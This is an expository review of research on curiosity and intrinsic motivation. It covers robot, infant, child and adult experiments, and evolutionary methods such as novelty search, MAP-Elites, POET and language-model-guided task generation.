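Forestier and colleagues built a robot that had to learn a chain of skills. The robot was a humanoid torso that sat in front of two joysticks and moved its left arm. The right joystick controlled a second, smaller robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball turned on lights when it moved fast and made a sound when it hit the edge. The left joystick controlled nothing. There were also eight things that the humanoid couldn't affect, including two other robots that moved at random.

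The robot set itself goals such as moving a joystick along a particular path. It chose which object to practise with mainly by its recent progress, then picked a goal for that object at random. Forestier and colleagues compared this with four alternatives: random movements, goals only for the ball, goals for a randomly chosen object, and a sequence of objects that the engineers arranged from easy to hard. The table shows the median percentage of possible positions (or levels of light and pitches of sound) that the robots produced.

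| Object | Random movements | Ball goals only | Random object | Object chosen by progress | Engineers' sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 24 | 19 | 24 | 23 | 22 |
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Small robot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

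Random movements were as good as any other method for exploring hand positions, but they failed at later skills, each of which depends on an earlier one. A random movement had about a 3 per cent chance of moving the left joystick and almost no chance of moving the small robot. Practising with the left joystick gave the arm a 3.3 per cent chance of hitting the right joystick, and practising with the right joystick moved the small robot 23 per cent of the time.

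When the robot's only goal was to move the ball, which is the goal an engineer might care about, it did no better than a robot moving at random, because every attempt that failed to touch the ball got much the same score. This is the problem of rare rewards again, and practising with other objects solved it.

However, the robot didn't need a reward for progress to get that practice. Choosing objects at random gave most of the improvement, and the engineers' sequence did about as well as the robot's own choices. In a similar experiment in the video game Minecraft, the engineers' sequence had the highest median result for every object. An engineer who already knows how the objects are connected can therefore replace the drive, although this gets harder with more objects.

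Choosing by progress helped most when there was a lot that the robot couldn't learn. Forestier and colleagues showed this with a simulated arm that used sticks to fetch toys. When the arm could control all five objects, choosing at random worked as well as choosing by progress. Adding ten objects that the arm couldn't control made random choice less effective, but didn't affect choosing by progress.

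The method also included a rule, unrelated to motivation, for varying old movements. The robot kept the movement the same up to the moment the object started to move and changed only what came afterwards. It could then try new ways of using a stick without relearning how to pick it up, much as Go-Explore returns to a promising place before exploring. With this rule, 95 per cent of the simulated arm's attempts moved the stick, compared with 7 per cent without it. The robots that moved at random had neither goals nor this rule, so comparing them with the others doesn't show how much the goals contributed.

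### Commands with and without curiosity

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) ran a more direct test in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, using a simulated robot with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It had to follow commands made up of an action, a colour and a shape, such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Six actions, six colours and five shapes gave 180 commands. The robot trained on 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120 to see whether it could combine familiar words in new ways.

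In each trial, the robot had up to 30 steps to carry out a command in an arena with two objects. Its reward at each step was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\Vert\,p_t) + \alpha\,H(\pi_t).$$

The first term is an extrinsic reward for carrying out the command. The second is a curiosity reward for information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's estimates of the hidden state of the world before ($p_t$) and after ($q_t$) the latest observation. The last term rewards the robot for varying its movements. The coefficients $\eta$ and $\alpha$ weight the two added rewards.

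The robot also had a tutor, a feedback voice that named any goal the robot achieved, even one that nobody had asked for, in the same format as the commands. So a robot that pushed a blue cone forward while trying to find a red pillar would learn what the cone-pushing command meant. Tinker and colleagues compared robots with no curiosity reward, robots with curiosity about what they saw and felt, and robots with curiosity about the tutor's feedback as well.

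Ten robots trained under each condition. After 60,000 rounds of training, those with full curiosity succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the untrained commands, compared with 41 per cent for those without curiosity. The robots without curiosity were still improving, so Tinker and colleagues continued their training, and their success rate reached 80.8 per cent at 120,000 rounds. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity was "not strictly necessary" for this kind of generalisation but made learning much faster.

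Halving the training time could matter a great deal for a physical robot. If each step took a second, 60,000 full-length trials would take three weeks and 120,000 would take six. But this difference is only in how long training takes, and a designer could also reduce it by using several robots at once.

A growing gap on harder tasks would be better evidence of a practical need. There is a hint of one in OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), a graph from the researchers' institute, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. According to its caption, the benefit was greatest on complex tasks such as pushing, where the robot has to find the right object, go to it and push it in the right direction. But the extra training brought the overall success rates close together, so the robots without curiosity may mostly have learned more slowly.

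The range of commands also made a large difference, and curiosity didn't make up for a narrow one. In a separate experiment, curious robots that trained on a third of 48 commands succeeded on only 29 per cent of the rest. Robots with 180 commands to draw on had more evidence that a word such as "red" meant the same thing in different sentences.

In a third experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, so that the robot had to approach a green pole when told to watch a magenta pillar, and vice versa. Nine out of ten robots first made some progress on these exceptions, then got worse as they learned the general pattern, and later recovered. Children go through a similar phase when they start saying "goed" instead of "went". On average, the robots eventually succeeded on 51 per cent of the exceptions, but individual results ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. All these robots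 were curious, so the experiment doesn't show whether curiosity contributed to this decline and recovery.

Partway through training, curious robots also repeatedly knocked objects over when no command called for it. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker compares this to play and suggests that it helped the robots learn faster. The overall speedup fits that explanation, but a direct test would have to stop the robots from knocking objects over while keeping the rest of the curiosity reward.

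Both groups of robots earned extrinsic rewards and heard the tutor's feedback, so neither relied on curiosity alone. The robots without curiosity apparently also kept the reward for varied movement, which Tinker and colleagues class as intrinsic. That reward is a borderline case, because it encourages variety in what the robot does regardless of what it learns or experiences as a result. If it counts as an intrinsic motivation, then even these slower robots had one.

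### What the designers supplied

How designers describe a robot's goals can matter more than how the robot chooses among them. Forestier and colleagues also tested robots whose goals each covered every object, such as moving the hand, both joysticks and the ball to particular places in a single attempt. Many of these goals were impossible, and the robots explored almost nothing except hand positions. The more successful robots had a separate set of goals for each object. They also received each object's path as ready-made data, so they didn't have to discover from a camera image that a joystick was a separate thing.

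*Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) tries to remove part of this help by having the learner work out its own description of possible goals. The learner does this by observing another agent's behaviour, so it still depends on that agent to show it what can happen.

Even with ready-made goals, a robot can keep making progress without learning much that is new. In the joystick experiment, the reward for practising hand movements stayed high for a very long time because the robot had so many similar paths to learn. An agent could likewise keep making progress by counting to larger and larger numbers.

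The experiments were also too short and too limited to show open-ended learning. The dog's runs lasted a day at most, and the joystick robots made about 20,000 movements each. Longer runs alone wouldn't have been enough, because the dog had only three yes-or-no readings to predict and the simulated robot had only 180 commands to learn. Even a robot with an ideal drive would have run out of things to learn. To test whether robots need a drive for open-ended learning, researchers would have to keep adding new kinds of objects and compare robots with and without the drive for as long as both kept improving.

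## Studies of curiosity in infants, children, adults and animals

People are the best-known open-ended learners, and they are curious from infancy. Many researchers see this as a reason to make machines curious too. BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning* notes that infants prefer situations in which the outcome depends on what they do, and that artificial agents programmed to seek empowerment learn complex tasks faster. It says these findings suggest that curiosity and a drive for control are "critical component processes" in developing artificial intelligence. But people might be able to learn most of what they know without being curious.

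### Paying for useless information

Harlow's monkeys worked at their puzzles without a food reward, but they may have done so because they had little else to do in their cages. A stricter test is whether subjects will give up a reward or risk harm to satisfy their curiosity. In 2024, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues reported that monkeys would give up juice for information about future rewards. In 2020, Johnny Lau and colleagues reported that adults would risk an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick.

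Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) explain in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* that most of the recent experiments let people or animals ask about a future event without being able to act on the answer. An ideal reward maximiser would give up no reward for such information. Animals that seek it anyway may be following a rule of thumb that works well in the wild, where early news of food or danger is usually useful. Such a rule amounts to a built-in drive, because the animal seeks information without working out how useful it is.

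*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expect to make does not affect how curious they are. If curiosity depended on the net benefit of an answer, people would be less curious when the answer took more work to get. They may still decide that an answer isn't worth the trouble, but that calculation doesn't seem to be part of curiosity itself.

These experiments separate curiosity from food, money and comfort, but not from reward in the reinforcement learning sense. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* cites evidence that decisions to satisfy curiosity engage the same dopamine circuits as hunger, including the nucleus accumbens. We would expect this if, as Barto argues, the brain contains a critic that can respond to information as well as to food.

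### A preference for what can be learned

In two experiments, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured when 7- and 8-month-olds looked away from a sequence of events. They used an ideal learner, a statistical model that learns from the same sequence, to calculate how surprising each event should be. An event's complexity is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it.

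Suppose a toy can pop out of any of three boxes, and it has come out of the left one nine times in a row. A simple learner that starts with a count of one for each box would give the left box a probability of 10/12 next time and each of the others 1/12. If the toy came out of the left box again, that event would have a complexity of about 0.3 bits. If it came out of either of the other boxes, the complexity would be about 3.6 bits.

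Kidd and colleagues found that infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. A learner rewarded for prediction error would have watched the most surprising events longest. The researchers suggest that infants try to take in information at an intermediate rate, which would stop them from wasting attention on what they already know or can't learn. A learner rewarded for learning progress would show a similar pattern, but the experiments measured the complexity of events, not how fast the infants were learning. The infants may also have looked away from the most complex events because they couldn't follow them.

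Experiments with older children measured learning progress more directly. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The characters followed predictable but noisy patterns, and the children could switch characters whenever they liked. They tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Children who were more interested in making progress learned better.

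Adults behave in much the same way. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that adults stayed longer in an environment when they were learning faster there, and that novelty and expected progress influenced where they went next.

### Adults choosing what to practise

The experiment by Ten and colleagues is useful here because it included a task that nobody could learn. They analysed data from 382 adults who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined their favourite food. In the next family, they also differed in a second feature, which had no effect on the food they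 liked. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on two features together. In the last family, the food was random, like the picture on the noisy television.

After 15 practice turns with each family, the players had 250 turns to use as they wished. Ten et al. told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no learning goal. Everyone received a dollar, however well they did.

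| | Told to learn | No learning goal |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the easiest family | 21% | 33% |
| Turns on the family with an irrelevant feature | 19% | 21% |
| Turns on the hardest learnable family | 23% | 22% |
| Turns on the random family | 37% | 23% |
| Players who mastered all three learnable families | 45% | 28% |

More than a quarter of the players with no learning goal mastered everything there was to learn. They had to complete 250 turns to be paid, but they could have spent them all on the easiest monsters. Telling people to learn raised the proportion who succeeded, but it also led them to spend more time on the random family, where the effort was wasted.

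To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of family $i$ on turn $t$ is

$$U_{i,t} = w_{\mathrm{PC}}\,\mathrm{PC}_{i,t} + w_{\mathrm{LP}}\,\mathrm{LP}_{i,t}.$$

PC is the player's success rate over the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights $w$ differ from person to person. For over 70 per cent of the players in each group, this model fitted better than versions with only one of the two terms.

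However, this doesn't mean most people sought progress. The average scaled weight on progress was only 0.06 in the group told to learn and 0.08 in the other, and the weights varied so widely that many must have been negative. Apparently, some players preferred families on which they were improving, while others tended to leave them.

Of the players who mostly chose families on which they were making progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mostly chose whatever they got wrong. The second group increasingly chose the random monsters. A robot rewarded for learning progress differs in the same way from one rewarded for prediction error. But the players weren't assigned these strategies at random, so those who followed progress may also have been better learners in other ways.

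### Whether curiosity runs out

People tend to lose curiosity about an object once they understand it, but they may then become curious about something harder. Without such a shift, curiosity would be of limited use for open-ended learning. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports this sort of shift, and cites earlier findings that infants, children and adults all favour material of medium complexity. The level that counts as medium would then rise with a person's knowledge.

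The neuroscientists Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir argue in the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026) that finding answers increases people's curiosity. If they are right, human curiosity differs from a reward for learning progress on a fixed set of tasks, because that reward must eventually run out. The reason may be that an answer often raises new questions. In that case, the world's supply of connected questions would matter as much as the drive itself.

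### People and agents in the same game

Most experiments on curiosity offer only a few choices. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a richer environment, a game called Crafter that resembles Minecraft. Players search for food and water, fight monsters, collect materials and make tools. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. When a player dies, the game starts again in a new world.

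The participants were 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. They learned what the buttons did, but saw no score and had no stated goal. They could play for up to 20 minutes and stop whenever they liked. On average, the children took over 1,300 actions and the adults over 2,700.

Lidayan and colleagues also trained three kinds of artificial agent, with 13 agents of each kind, for a million steps each. One kind was rewarded for entropy, another for information gain, and the third for reaching the game's achievements, an extrinsic reward. A fourth kind acted at random.

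Adults scored higher than both kinds of curious agent on every measure of exploration. Children did about as well as the agents rewarded for information gain, except that they covered more of the map. The agents with the extrinsic reward did better than the curious agents on most measures, and matched the adults on the average share of achievements reached per life. Their reward was based on something close to that share, so the match mainly shows that the training worked.

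The researchers then calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment for each person's play. Adults who scored higher on any of the three also tended to reach more achievements. Children's progress also correlated with entropy and empowerment, but its correlation with information gain was weaker. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may try many actions that have no effect, which raises their information gain but doesn't help them progress.

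The result for information gain changed between versions of the study. The 2023 workshop version, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that human exploration consistently correlated with all three measures. In a preprint with the same title as the final paper, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) found the correlation only for entropy and empowerment. With about 25 people in each group, a correlation like this can easily depend on details of the analysis. The study's information gain measure is also closer to a visit count, because it depends on how often a player has tried each action in each situation, not on how much the player's beliefs have changed.

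### Why the correlations can't show a need

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy, information gain and empowerment drive people's performance in Crafter, but there are several other explanations. Someone who is good at games, or who keeps playing for longer, will probably unlock more achievements and visit more situations. Experience with Minecraft could have the same effect, and the preprint reports that 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played it.

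The measures also overlap with progress because of how they are defined. The researchers described a player's situation partly by what the player was carrying, so making a pickaxe put the player in a new situation and tended to raise entropy. They calculated total empowerment by adding up the control a player had experienced in every situation, so a player who got further for any reason would tend to score higher, even without wanting control.

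The preprint's results for artificial agents are direct evidence that an agent's scores can be misleading about its motives. The agents with the extrinsic reward attained more empowerment than the children, although nobody had rewarded the agents for it. The agents rewarded for entropy attained less entropy than the other trained agents.

Even if a wish for control drove the players, other motives might have taken them just as far. To find out whether control matters, researchers could change the game so that the actions offering the most control no longer lead to achievements, and see which actions people choose. They could also train an agent with an empowerment reward, which this study didn't do.

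The players' own words suggest that goals also motivated them. Many talked to themselves as they played, saying things like "now I can get some stones". Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. Setting goals may therefore help children to explore, as it helps autotelic agents. But the sample is tiny, and children who know what to do next may simply find it easier to say so.

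### Networks with an infant's curiosity

*Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, a 2026 paper by Francesco Poli and colleagues, makes a stronger causal claim. The researchers first studied how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored. They then built a similar form of curiosity into artificial neural networks, which chose what to practise from 20 cognitive tasks. The networks also had biophysical constraints like those on a real brain.

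Poli and colleagues say that curiosity and these constraints were together "sufficient" for several features of human brains and thinking to emerge. The networks' architecture came to resemble that of the adult brain, and their connections developed similarly to human synapses. The networks could also combine what they had learned to deal with new problems. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity helps make brains complex, and is not only a consequence of their complexity.

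A comparison with less curious networks would give better evidence of whether curiosity was needed. DoNews' *研究发现好奇心驱动类脑结构演化*, a news brief in Chinese, describes such a comparison. According to the brief, the team trained thousands of networks and used a threshold on the rate of learning to decide when a network should change tasks. Highly curious networks reached a stage of development like that of a 20-year-old's brain, while less curious ones stalled at about the level of a 9-year-old's. These figures are provisional because the brief is machine-written.

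If the figures are right, curiosity made a large difference to these networks, but it might not have been necessary. A teacher might have achieved the same result by giving the networks the same tasks in a good order, as the engineers did for the joystick robot. The obvious control would be a second group of infant-like networks trained on the exact sequence of tasks that the first group chose.

Bownds (2026), a blogger who reprinted the abstract, adds that reproducing some properties of the brain doesn't show that infants' brains develop by the same algorithm. The networks also had only 20 tasks, all supplied by the researchers, so even if they had mastered every one, the result would be evidence about how brains might develop, not about learning without limit.

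### The argument from evolution

Exploring takes time and energy and can be dangerous, so evolution would probably have eliminated curiosity if it hadn't helped animals to survive and reproduce. It could help by teaching animals things that become useful only later, as with the simulated animals that opened boxes before there was any food in them. Much of what children learn also becomes useful only later. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and co-author of the Crafter study, argued in 2020 that childhood is a solution to the tension between exploring and using what one already knows.

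This is good evidence that curiosity helped learners in our ancestors' position. Their lives were short, any mistake could injure them or lose them food, and most of what they learned was lost when they died. But an engineer can copy a trained network, run thousands of simulations at once and restart a simulated robot after it walks off a cliff. The argument therefore applies better to a physical robot that has to learn alone than to software with plenty of data that is easy to collect.

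Evolution may also have favoured curiosity because the alternatives used too much energy. A better memory helped the simulated worm-eating bird more than an extra reward for neglected actions did, but a real bird would need a larger or better brain to remember more, and that brain would use more energy.

Biologists can't remove a child's curiosity, so the closest they can get is to compare children who differ in curiosity. In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, de Boer, Poli and colleagues followed infants into early childhood. Those whose attention depended more on how much they could learn tended to have higher cognitive ability later. But caregivers' responsiveness, nutrition and socioeconomic conditions also strongly shape development, as PsyPost's *infants who display greater curiosity tend to develop higher cognitive abilities* points out.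 Responsive parents, for example, might make a child both more curious and more able. If all the children were curious to some extent, the study also couldn't show what a child would learn without curiosity.

### Teaching and culture

Gopnik still sees a large gap between children and machines. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), she uses three stories, one about a digital child, to illustrate abilities that machines lack. In the Crafter paper, Gopnik and her co-authors suggest that exploration may be a foundational human capacity that doesn't require explicit instruction or training. They conclude that people have more effective forms of intrinsic motivation than the agents they tested.

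One reply is that people owe much of their learning to one another. Monkeys are curious too, but each generation of monkeys learns roughly what the last one did. A child can learn in a few months arithmetic that took adults many generations to develop. Children a thousand years ago were presumably about as curious as children are now, but they couldn't have gone on to learn chemistry or programming. The main change since then is how much knowledge other people can pass on.

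From the beginning, teaching also influences what children pay attention to. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of infants in the UK and Singapore suggesting that eye contact helps them decide which words are worth learning. An infant who relies on a speaker's gaze doesn't have to work out alone which sounds matter. The tutor in Tinker and colleagues' experiments gave similar help, even to the robots without curiosity.

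Culture can't completely replace curiosity, because somebody has to discover things before anyone can teach them. Some discoveries come from curiosity, but others come from people trying to cure a disease, win a war or make money. A few curious people can find things out for a whole society, and the rest can learn from them for other reasons, such as passing an exam or keeping a job. Human history is therefore better evidence that a population needs some curious members than that every learner must be curious.

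## Evolutionary search that rewards novelty

A population of simple computer programs can keep producing new behaviour even when none of them is curious. Evolutionary algorithms test many candidate programs, such as neural networks that steer a robot, copy the best ones with small random changes (mutations) and discard the rest. They normally select the candidates that come closest to some goal, but in 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried selecting those that behaved most unusually.

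### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, explain this method, novelty search, in detail. The researcher first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour as a point. For a robot in a maze, the point could be the place where it ends up. The algorithm then repeats a loop:

1. It tests each new robot and records its point.
2. It finds the $k$ nearest points, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. The robot's novelty is its mean distance from them:

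$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

3. It adds the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. It copies and mutates the robots with the highest novelty.

Suppose $k=2$ and, ignoring the rest of the population for simplicity, the archive holds robots that ended up at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 1), in metres. Robot A stops at (1, 2), which is 1 metre and 2 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. Robot B stops at (4, 5), which is 4 metres and 5 metres from its two nearest, so its novelty is 4.5. The algorithm breeds from B and, if the threshold is 3, adds only B to the archive. A later robot that stops at (4, 4) would have scored about 3.6 before B joined the archive, but now scores 2.

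If the goal is at (1, 3), just across a wall from A, a search that rewards closeness to the goal will favor A and may never find the way around the wall.

Novelty search is unlikely to wander forever, because many different networks make a robot stop in the same place, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Lehman and Stanley also used a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. For example, a two-legged robot initially scores well by falling over in new ways. Once the search has found those ways, a robot has to take some steps to do anything new.

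### When a goal misleads

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two simulated mazes with dead ends that lead towards the goal. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| How the algorithm chose parents | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| At random | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tests to find a solution, compared with 56,334 for the search that rewarded closeness. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random. With a simulated two-legged robot, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance.

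Lehman and Stanley conclude that rewarding progress toward an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. They compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to get free. The intermediate steps to a solution often don't resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that more ambitious objectives provide less useful guidance.

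Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred images by repeatedly choosing which ones to mutate. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of a picture of a car bred there through a frog, an eye and a face. Someone trying to breed a car would have had little reason to keep the face.

One objection is that the maze experiment shows a fault in the measure of progress, not in having a goal. Straight-line distance ignores walls, and a reward based on distance along the corridors wouldn't have led robots into dead ends. But the designer has to know the route to calculate that distance. This is easy for a maze and impossible for an invention nobody has made yet, so the argument against rewarding progress toward a goal is stronger for ambitious goals.

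How badly an objective misleads a search also depends on the search method. Earle and colleagues note that evolution fails when it aims directly at known Picbreeder images, but that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works well if the network's layout is fixed in advance. Reproducing a known image is still easier than finding one worth aiming at.

### Deciding which differences count

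Novelty search does much worse when there are too many easy ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could score well by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Cuccu and Gomez likewise found no advantage for novelty alone on a task with a much larger range of possible solutions.

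The description of behaviour can create the same problem. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) used a task in which mutations had to move a point across a 100-by-100 grid to a particular corner. Each candidate also had three other points that didn't affect success. When the description covered only the relevant point, the search took 63,440 tests on average. When it also included two of the irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs failed within 2 million tests, and with all three, 29 failed.

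Whether a coarser description helps depends on which behaviours it treats as identical. Kistemaker and Whiteson roughly halved the number of behaviours by treating pairs of squares as identical. When they paired squares that were equally promising starting points, the average number of tests fell to 27,427. When they paired promising squares with unpromising ones, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

Lehman and Stanley had some evidence that long descriptions don't harm novelty search. In the hard maze, describing each robot's route with 400 numbers worked about as well as using only its final position. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the extra numbers add little because a robot's positions at different times in that maze are closely correlated. In the medium maze, where the correlation is weaker, describing eight positions slowed the search down. In a star-shaped maze, however, eight positions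 worked better than one, and Kistemaker and Whiteson could only speculate about why.

They conclude that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem. A designer who describes robots by where they stop has already decided that location matters. The designer doesn't have to know which locations are good, as a fitness function would require, but novelty search still needs some human guidance.

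### Combining novelty with quality

Novelty search doesn't reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. A robot that staggers to a new place scores as well as one that walks there. Quality-diversity methods instead look for the best candidate for each kind of behaviour. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each.

For example, walking robots might be sorted into cells by posture and stride length. Suppose the best upright robot with short strides covers 3 metres, and a mutated copy covers 4. If the copy is also upright with short strides, it replaces the original. If it has long strides, it belongs in a different cell, and replaces the robot there if that robot covers less than 4 metres. A mutation that doesn't help one kind of walking can therefore improve another.

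Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a similar system that evolved images for many categories at once. A good image in one category often descended from images in categories that seemed unrelated. Wang and colleagues also regard Go-Explore, the program that played Montezuma's Revenge from an archive of game situations, as a variation on quality-diversity search.

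A quality-diversity search can still run out of new things to find. A grid of 100 cells can hold only 100 kinds of robot, and once every cell is full, the search can only find better robots of those kinds. Dividing the grid into smaller cells delays this, but the extra robots may differ only in unimportant ways. Wang and colleagues argue that the environment has to change too.

### Evolving the problems as well

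Their program, POET, evolves obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that cross them. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and repeats these steps:

1. It mutates courses whose walkers already do well, for example by widening a gap or raising a tree stump.
2. It rejects new courses that are too hard or too easy for the current walkers, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest.
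3. It trains each walker on its own course, with an ordinary reward for moving forward and a penalty of 100 for falling.
4. It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces any walker that a newcomer beats.

Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well below the 230 that counted as solving a course, because the walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid falling. Training walkers on a flat course that gradually became more like the target often worked for the easier targets, but not for the harder ones. However, every target was a course that POET had already solved, so the comparison left out any courses that the gradual method could solve and POET couldn't.

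Swapping walkers between courses was essential. On flat ground, one walker learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its offspring on a course with stumps had to stand up to jump over them. POET then moved that upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Without such swaps, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. This experiment doesn't show whether POET also needed its preference for novel courses.

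The walkers had no curiosity reward. The preference for novelty was in the procedure that chose their courses, much as AdA's training procedure chose tasks for a single learner. POET could also vary only the course features its designers allowed. *AI-GAs* (2019) acknowledges that these features (rough ground, gaps and obstacles) were too simple to produce great diversity.

### Language models as judges and inventors

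Giving a search more freedom makes it harder to tell which new things are worth having. A task can be learnable without being interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal from endless slightly different positions. *OMNI* (2023) proposed letting a language model judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that it has absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from its training text.

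In OMNI-EPIC, a language model receives some earlier tasks, proposes a new one and writes the code for its simulated world and reward. The model then compares the task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, and the result influences later proposals. For example, after agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two. When agents failed an obstacle course, it produced one with fewer obstacles.

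Faldor and colleagues found that removing either the archive or the judgement of whether a task was interesting made the tasks less diverse. With both in place, the number of interesting tasks that agents had solved was still rising when the runs ended. The second result is weaker evidence because a language model also decided which tasks counted as interesting. The runs that trained agents were also short, and in the one they describe, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6.

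An archive can also keep growing without becoming much more varied. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model checks whether each new entry differs from its nearest neighbours. The archive kept growing, but its average diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries filled gaps in the area it already covered.

Other systems use language models to propose the variants. Random mutations usually break a computer program, but a language model can make a large change that still works. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes quality-diversity archives as a core part of such systems, including AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind uses to discover algorithms. These systems usually need a program to score the results, but *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses language models to judge quality too. *DEI* (2026) warns that each model has its own biases,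 so a search that relies on one model may miss whole kinds of solution.

Earle and colleagues observed such habits when they replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images, and gave it no goal beyond its own preferences. It repeatedly chose the same favourites, and its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same shapes. On a measure of how widely the images' captions differed, it scored 0.696, compared with 0.692 for random choices and 0.730 for people.

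They then tried several ways to increase variety. Letting the model see its whole session and asking it to explain why each image was new left the score at 0.697. Making a quarter of its selection steps random raised the score to 0.717. Giving it 1,000 personalities, one per visit, raised the score to 0.734, slightly above the human score, although 10 to 20 per cent of those images were meaningless patterns. Changing the personality between visits therefore increased variety more than asking the model to seek novelty. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it fixated more on perfecting particular images.

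### Novelty without a motive

A novelty bonus in reinforcement learning changes the agent that receives it. In novelty search, a robot never receives its novelty score, which only determines whether it has descendants. The population can therefore spread through a maze even though no robot in it tends to explore.

Doncieux and Laflaquière (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, found that selecting for novelty favours candidates whose offspring readily behave in new ways, even when the range of possible behaviours is limited. This tendency is a property of lineages, and no individual needs to have any motivation for it to arise.

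Whether novelty search has a built-in drive therefore depends on what we count as the learner. The individual robots have no such drive, but the search as a whole is guided almost entirely by a reward for novelty that its designers built in. This makes it a poor example of open-ended learning without intrinsic motivation.

Biological evolution is a better example, because it has produced new forms of life for more than a billion years with no final goal and no designer rewarding novelty. Being different can help an organism, for instance by letting it use food that its competitors can't, and some animals prefer mates with rare features. But Lehman and Stanley say there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty. Some biologists think much of life's complexity arose by drift, as a by-product of random change, though this is controversial.

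If reproduction counts as evolution's reward, it is an ordinary reward for leaving descendants, not one for learning or novelty. Evolution would then support the view that ordinary reward can be enough in a rich and changing world.

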